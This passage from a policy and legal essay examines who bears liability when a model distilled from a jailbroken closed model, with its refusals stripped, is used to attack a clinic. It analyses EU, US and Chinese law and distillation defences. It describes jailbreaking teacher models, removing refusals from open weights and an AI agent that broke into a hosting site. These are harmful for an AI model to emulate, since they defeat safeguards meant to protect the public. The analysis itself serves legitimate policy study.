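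The directive applies only to products marketed after December 9, 2026, and the patient would sue under the national law that implements it. If Birch published its weights before that date, they remain under a 1985 directive whose application to software is disputed. Cedar's assistant could still come under the new directive if Cedar launched it after that date.

The directive excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity", according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) uses "and" instead of "or". The difference matters to Birch, which developed the student as a business but gave the weights away. Under the Parliament's wording, Birch could argue that free supply is enough for the exclusion. The patient could reply that the supply is commercial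 too, because Birch publishes free weights to attract paying customers to its hosted service. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

Birch could also argue that a file of weights is only information, which the directive does not count as a product. It could point out that the directive refers to AI "systems", a term that the AI Act distinguishes from models. However, the directive describes open-source software in terms of shared source code, and a company that publishes weights often keeps its training code and data private, which counts against Birch. Courts have not yet decided these points.

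Cedar has a much weaker case against liability because it sells a finished product under its own name. According to Cyber Laws, a legal reference site, liability applies when a company builds open-source software into a commercial product, so Cedar may have to pay for a defect that came from Birch's weights. Reed Smith writes that companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, so Cedar cannot avoid it through its terms of sale.

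The patient's main difficulty is showing that the assistant was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking reasonably foreseeable use into account. A coding assistant that deleted a customer's family photographs would fairly clearly be defective, but it is less clear that one is defective because a criminal used it to carry out an attack. The patient would argue that people are entitled to expect such a tool to refuse to attack a clinic. If the court agreed, the customer's part in the harm would not reduce what Cedar owed the patient. The clinic could not claim for its own losses under the directive, because only individuals can.

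The EU planned a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) says claimants can still rely on contracts or other forms of liability, which mostly means national negligence law.

### What a breach of Alder's terms gives the patient

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. If Alder's terms do the same, Alder can close Birch's accounts and sue for breach of contract in an American court. It would have more trouble claiming copyright in the outputs, because US copyright law protects only works with human authors.

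The breach gives the patient almost no direct help. Under ordinary American contract law, an outsider can enforce a promise only if the parties meant the outsider to benefit from it, but the ban on training competitors protects Alder's business. Breaking a private contract also doesn't automatically make Birch negligent towards other people, whereas breaking a safety statute might. The patient could still use the breach as evidence, for instance that Birch knew it was getting around a safeguard.

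Alder's terms do not bind Cedar, which never accepted them. They may not bind Birch either if it bought Alder's answers from a reseller. Birch's license may forbid criminal use, but that ban helps the patient no more than Alder's terms do. The license also cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it.

### Negligence and the customer's crime

In an American negligence claim, the patient must show that a company owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the injury. One classic test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a loose barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

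$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *ΔP* is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose restoring the student's refusals would cost Birch $100,000 and lower the chance of a $50 million loss by half a percentage point. The expected benefit is $250,000, so Birch should have done it. But Birch would reply that anyone can strip the refusals out again. If the precaution lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the benefit is $50,000 and leaving it out was not careless. Courts seldom have such numbers, but the weakness of model-level safeguards could help a company that left them out. The same weakness could also hurt Birch, because the patient could argue that publishing the weights at all was careless.

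Birch and Cedar would also argue that the customer's crime breaks the link between their conduct and the injury. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was unforeseeable. They are less likely to accept it when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, includes this rule. A company that trains a model on instructions for breaking into computers and then publishes it without safeguards would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. The case against Cedar depends on what it knew or should have tested for, since it may not have known where the student's skills came from.

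Alder is much better protected. American law does not generally require a company to control strangers, and Birch's jailbreak, Cedar's sale and the customer's crime all came between Alder's conduct and the injury. But if Alder had publicly warned that distilled models might lack safeguards, as Anthropic has, the patient could use the warning to show that the harm was foreseeable.

The patient must also prove that the injury would probably not have happened without the assistant. Other unguarded open-weight models are available, so each company could argue that the customer would have used one of those. The patient's best answer would be evidence that Birch's model succeeded where the others failed. No American court appears to have ruled on such a claim against the publisher of a derived model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability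 claims over a chatbot go forward, but that case was about harm to the chatbot's own user rather than to the victim of a user's crime.

### American statutes and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Alder may have these duties. Birch's student was trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one sixteenth of the threshold, and the law does not count the teacher's compute toward the total. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the patient could not use it to sue.

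As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act also covered models that a developer made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature then removed this clause and adopted California's definitions. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

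The removed clause might have covered the largest distillation campaigns, but not Birch's short training run, which would have cost far less than $5 million. A rule based on spending, like one based on compute, can miss small training runs.

As of mid-November, Congress had considered several measures but passed none aimed at distillation. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, without objection, and that the bill would create a public list of distillation attackers. Critics object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at any time. They would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. On November 15, *The Case for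 Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

A bipartisan bill from October would have the federal government write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill is not mainly about whether a model trained on another model's outputs is safe. A Senate draft comes closer to addressing safety, because it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, which could include California's and New York's.

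The executive branch could put Birch on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no company had been listed for distillation by mid-October, although Zhipu was already on the list. A listing would make it harder for Birch to buy American chips but would not by itself stop Cedar from downloading the weights.

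### China's rules on public services

China's main rules for Birch are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They require providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and act when their service produces illegal content. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

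These duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, and they do not mention published weights. Birch must follow the measures for any chatbot it runs in China, but they probably do not apply if it only publishes weights for others to download. A Chinese company that builds a public service on those weights would have these duties itself. Cedar's sales in France and the United States would not trigger them.

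Even where the measures apply, it is unclear whether answers that Birch obtained by breaking an American company's terms come from a "lawful source". Alder might have a stronger claim under China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, which forbids businesses from obtaining a competitor's lawfully held data by fraud or by getting around technical protections. That claim would protect Alder's business but not the patient. China may also restrict releases for its own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

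### Enforcement abroad and proof of origin

Birch chose to jailbreak the model, but it is the hardest company to pursue legally. The EU's open-source exemption removes Birch's duty to keep a representative in Europe, so the AI Office may have nobody local to contact. An American court would have to decide whether publishing weights worldwide gives it jurisdiction over Birch, and the patient would then have to collect any damages in China, where courts enforce only some American judgments. Cedar is more practical to pursue because it has customers and probably assets in both Europe and the United States, even though it may never have heard of the jailbreak.

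Tracing the weights is also hard, because people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. But some claims don't require proof of what the student model trained on.

| Claim | Proof that Birch trained on Alder's answers |
|---|---|
| Alder sues Birch for using false accounts | Not needed |
| Alder sues Birch for training a competitor | Needed |
| The Commission fines Birch for leaving Alder out of its training summary | Needed |
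| The patient sues Cedar over a defective product | Not needed |
| The patient sues Birch for publishing an unsafe model | Helpful but not essential |
| The patient sues Alder for failing to stop the jailbreak | Needed |

Tests of the student's behavior are rarely enough for the claims that need this proof. Alder can use its account logs to show what it sent to Birch, but not what Birch did with it. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a European court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Such an order against Cedar would help the patient, but it would produce only Cedar's own fine-tuning records and whatever Birch published about the model, because Cedar never had Birch's training data.

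## Who should bear responsibility

The injured patient in the last example may be able to collect only from Cedar, which never saw a jailbroken output. That outcome depends on where the companies keep their assets and what the patient can prove, so it may not be fair. Arguments about who ought to pay usually rely on four tests, which often point to different companies: who caused the danger, who could have foreseen it, who could have prevented it most cheaply, and who profits from it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for charging the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply, because this gives it a reason to prevent them.

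### The student's developer

Birch, the company that trained the student, chose the data and was able to test the model before publishing weights it cannot recall. It also contributed work of its own. Interconnects notes that a teacher's outputs often make a student unexpectedly worse, and that learning to use them well is a research problem. A developer that solves this problem deserves some credit for the student's abilities and more of the blame for the dangerous ones.

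Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can foresee. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to the model card, the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. By Zhipu's own figures, scores rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5% for GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, and from 24.4% to 54.4% at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Zhipu had rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them. Zhipu published these scores two weeks before it released the weights, so surprise was no longer a reasonable excuse by the time of release.

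Zhipu also profits from the model, through subscriptions that cost $18 to $168 a month.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen report that it gave selected partners early access and promised further security assessments and stronger safeguards. It also said only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote a risk framework with Zhipu, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Zhipu released the weights on August 28, after what it called two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026).

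Requiring other developers to delay release too would let trusted partners use each model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have it, which helps even if the model's safeguards later fail. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software. Anthropic defeated the safeguards on Zhipu's model, removing its refusals for about $4,400. Zhipu can check who uses its own service but not who runs a downloaded copy.

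The delay also may not have applied to every version of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still due. The article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much the earlier release mattered.

None of these accounts mentions a test result that would have made Zhipu cancel the release. Without such a condition, a delay gives defenders time to prepare but does not protect anyone if the model turns out to be too dangerous to release. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss is a better basis for a standard of care, because OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Few developers could afford to imitate an attacker who has millions of dollars to spend, but a company that can train a model like GLM-5.3 can afford to strip the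 refusals from a copy and test that. It could decide in advance which scores would stop the release, then publish the results.

### What defenders gain and what is already available

Zhipu's best reply is that defenders need these tools too. It argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should not have to depend on a few closed developers. It has also promised to audit selected open-source projects. Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open-weight models, said it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems.

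A related reply is that a new model adds little danger if attackers already have similar tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that policymakers should look at a model's marginal risk:

$$\text{Marginal risk} = R(\text{existing tools and the new model}) - R(\text{existing tools})$$

*R* is the expected harm after accounting for defenses. They found that the research available at the time was not enough to measure this difference for open models.

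The comparison is still useful, but the baseline has changed a lot since 2024. Zhipu reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 added 22 points for anyone who could already download Kimi K3. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, but it does not belong in the baseline because only vetted organizations can use it.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. If ten developers publish models that each score three points higher than the last, each developer can truthfully say it added little, although attackers have gained 30 points. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on a certain date.

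If a developer discounts its model's risks because similar tools already exist, it should also discount the model's benefits, since defenders have those tools too.

Evidence about the baseline soon goes out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that alarm about open models may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to run code of its choosing, but GLM-5.3 later did so in the Japanese institute's tests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its own agent broke into Hugging Face. Brockman's warning could still be correct, but a benchmark cannot confirm it without evidence about real attacks.

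### The teacher's developer

Alder, the closed model's developer, built the ability that Birch copied, and its safeguards failed to stop the jailbreak. Alder may even have made money from the copying. As 许 reports, Anthropic acknowledges that distillers are paying customers and that defenses are expensive, so a closed developer's easiest course is to do nothing.

Alder can reply that it was the target of a fraud. The operations Anthropic describes used false identities, stolen payment cards, and access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Better protection against jailbreaks would have prevented only part of the transfer, because student models learn from harmless answers too. To prevent all of it, Alder would have to stop selling useful answers. It would be fairer to require Alder to make reasonable efforts to prevent large-scale collection.

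Anthropic's October disclosure gives some idea of what such efforts can achieve. Customers who opened programming accounts after August 31 cannot edit earlier parts of conversations with Anthropic's newest models, which blocks a common way of extracting hidden reasoning. The company also uses a two-stage classifier to screen for extraction attempts, and it tightens usage limits on accounts with repeated attempts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

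Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, so the figure appears to cover hidden reasoning rather than the ordinary answers that improved the chemistry students. It also cannot include collection that Anthropic has not detected.

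Cutting the data a distiller collects by 99% may reduce what a student model learns by much less. One percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be about 1.5 million, and the chemistry students stopped improving on some tasks after 500 examples. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that a distiller can select the most informative answers from whatever it collects, and reports that students still gained some ability from summarized reasoning.

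A single developer's defenses may also send distillers elsewhere, as Claude Fable's apparently did with Zhipu. If several teacher models have the skill a distiller wants, how easily the distiller can get it depends on the least protected one. This is why Anthropic wants other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to adopt similar defenses. The argument is sound even though Anthropic would benefit commercially if its competitors bore the same costs.

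### The burden on ordinary customers

Anthropic's defenses also affect people who aren't distilling anything. Some developers must update their software to work with the new restrictions. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity if it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Since September 24 it has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

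That rate sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare distillation is. Suppose a service receives *N* requests a day, of which *D* come from distillers. If its classifier catches a share *c* of the distillers' requests and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, the share of blocked requests that are legitimate is

$$\frac{f(N-D)}{f(N-D) + cD}$$

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The table is based on an invented total of one billion requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a classifier that catches 90% of distillation requests.

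| Distillers' requests per day | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 2,700,000 | 997,000 | 27% |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 999,700 | 79% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 999,970 | 97% |

If the defenses discourage distillers, most of the remaining blocks fall on legitimate customers, who also pay for the defenses. Anthropic's true rate is below 0.1% by an unstated amount, and its investigators consider payment details and network data before they attribute a campaign to a company. Even so, an occasional wrongful block is tolerable mainly because the customer can see it and complain.

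### Altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the collected data are less useful. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive would give an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. CyberInsider describes the advice as applying to high-confidence cases, which would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them.

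Even when a developer correctly identifies a distiller's account, altering the answers sent to it can mislead bystanders. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If Anthropic had altered the answers, it would have misled people who had done nothing wrong and did not know they were using Claude. A developer that knows about such relaying cannot treat everyone behind a distiller's account as a distiller.

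It is also uncertain how well altering a model's answers hinders distillation. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained a small Qwen student on 10,000 answers from a larger Qwen teacher, altered in various ways. When 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its mathematics and coding scores barely fell. Thorough paraphrasing did not reduce its mathematics score. Removing the reasoning from the answers cut that score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not lower its coding score.

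Jiang may understate what the defenses achieved, because the main measure divides the student's score by that of a student trained on unaltered answers. If a student scores 65 before training, 68 after training on normal answers and 65 after training on altered ones, the defense has prevented all learning, but the ratio is still 0.96. Jiang's student was already a capable chat model, so this could be a serious problem. On the other hand, the simulated distiller used every answer, while a real one could discard the bad ones.

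*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had more success. The method rewrites a teacher's finished reasoning to be less useful for training, and it made both Qwen and Llama students worse. Telling the teacher to write less useful reasoning from the start had almost no effect, and students stayed within 3% of their normal accuracy.

Distillers also look for altered answers, and the agencies describe quality checks built for this purpose. Planted mistakes are most likely to survive in subjects that are hard to check. In some of these subjects, such as drug interactions, a mistake can injure someone.

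A student trained on such answers may be dangerous in a new way, since training on incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Jiang did not test for misalignment, and there appears to be no published test of how many planted errors would cause it. Planting errors would be a poor safety measure if the student kept its coding ability but became misaligned.

Suppose Alder plants a false statement about a medicine in its answers to Birch, and a user of Cedar's product follows it and falls ill. Birch took the answers by fraud and failed to check them. Alder can argue that it owed Birch nothing and never dealt with the user. This defence is strong against Birch but weak against the user, because Alder wrote the falsehood knowing that a model might repeat it to strangers. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a thief shot by a spring-loaded gun that a homeowner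 had set in an empty house. If a property owner may not set a trap that seriously injures a thief, it is hard to see why a company may plant a falsehood that injures a thief's customers.

Alder can also block the request, close the account or withhold the reasoning, which are safer options because none of them puts a false statement into anyone's training data. If Alder plants errors anyway, it and Birch should both be responsible for the injuries those errors cause. The agencies' advice would be some evidence that Alder acted in good faith, but it would not help the user. "Subtly alter" could mean anything from giving a shorter explanation to giving a false one, and the agencies should specify which they mean.

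### Resellers and hosting sites

The resellers in Anthropic's September report have few good defenses. They profit directly from selling their customers' conversations, they know what the buyers want, and they would lose only those sales if they stopped. Someone who sells a conversation without knowing it will be used for training is less to blame, but a company that sells them in bulk to AI laboratories can hardly claim ignorance.

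The responsibility of hosting sites is harder to judge. They can delete a model with little effort, which keeps it from many casual users. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board known for extremist content. But a site cannot tell from a model's weights which other model's outputs the developer trained it on, and it receives too many models to test each one thoroughly. People can also upload a deleted model to another site.

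A rule against hosting models without refusals would be simple to apply, since uploaders often advertise the lack of refusals, but it would also obstruct safety research. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for example, needed student models with their refusals removed to measure what models could learn from Claude's answers. A site could instead have duties that match what it can realistically know. It could act promptly on credible evidence of danger, show which model each derived model came from, and require users of the most capable models without refusals to identify themselves.

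### People who modify, deploy or use the student

Someone who removes a student model's refusals and republishes the model has made a deliberate choice, but the danger also depends on the knowledge the model already contained. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, accuracy multiplied by compliance rate, can help divide the responsibility. In this made-up case, Birch's distillation raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, and a hobbyist's editing raises its compliance rate from 10% to 80%.

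| What has happened to the model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Distillation only | 70% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Editing only | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Both | 70% | 80% | 0.56 |

Birch's distillation adds 0.02 while the refusals are in place and 0.16 once they are gone. The hobbyist's editing adds 0.35 without the distillation and 0.49 with it. One way to split the total rise of 0.51 is to average the two figures for each party, a method game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives Birch a share of 0.09 and the hobbyist 0.42.

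These shares measure only cause. Birch should expect somebody to remove the refusals, so it is fairer to judge its decision to publish by the 0.16 than by the 0.02. The hobbyist is still responsible for making the model available to people who could not have edited it themselves.

Cedar, which sells the finished assistant, can't tell from the weights that Birch used jailbroken outputs. But it can test how the assistant behaves, screen its inputs and outputs with a classifier, and watch for abuse, and it earns money from each customer. It is therefore reasonable to hold Cedar responsible for the assistant's behavior but not for the history of its training data. A small company that lacks the staff to test for specialized dangers could buy access to the model from a host that has already tested for them.

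According to IT之家, Zhipu's license for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only for organizations that offer the model to others as a service and have annual revenue above $10 billion. The rule has some value because large cloud companies reach many people. But a criminal would probably prefer a small host with no checks, and the rule doesn't cover those.

The person who uses an assistant to attack a clinic bears the most blame. Companies that made the attack easier are also to blame when they could easily have prevented it. Ordinary users bear almost no blame.

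### Duties that several parties could share

Developers who publicly name the teacher models whose outputs they trained on would help everyone who later builds on or uses the resulting model. The EU already asks developers to name these teachers in their training summaries, and regulators could also ask how the developer obtained the outputs and whether it screened them for dangerous material. A developer that used false accounts would then have to admit it, so the worst offenders have the most reason to lie. Promising them protection from lawsuits would encourage honesty but also reward the fraud. As a compromise, developers could disclose the source confidentially to an independent tester, who could check the model for particular dangers without publishing the source.

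Independent testing is useful even when a developer conceals its data. Testers could examine a model as released and with its refusals removed, and compare the results with what is already available. They would need time and some help from the developer. A rushed test could clear a dangerous model, as the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 might have done. A delay like Zhipu's would do more good if outside testers had the weights during those weeks and could publish what they found.

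The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of access to share information about distillation campaigns. When one company bans a distiller, this could stop it from moving to another. But a customer whom one company wrongly suspects could also lose access to several services at once. Companies that share suspicions should therefore also share corrections and give customers a way to appeal.

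None of these duties guarantees that an injured person gets paid. Suppose a court finds Birch 60% responsible, Cedar 30% and Alder 10%, and Birch is out of reach. If each company owes only its own share, the patient recovers 40% of the loss. If Cedar must cover Birch's share too, the patient recovers everything, but Cedar pays three times its own share. If all developers of powerful models, closed and open, paid into a fund, it could cover the missing 60%. Careful developers would then partly pay for careless ones, unless the fund charged less to companies whose models had done well in independent tests.
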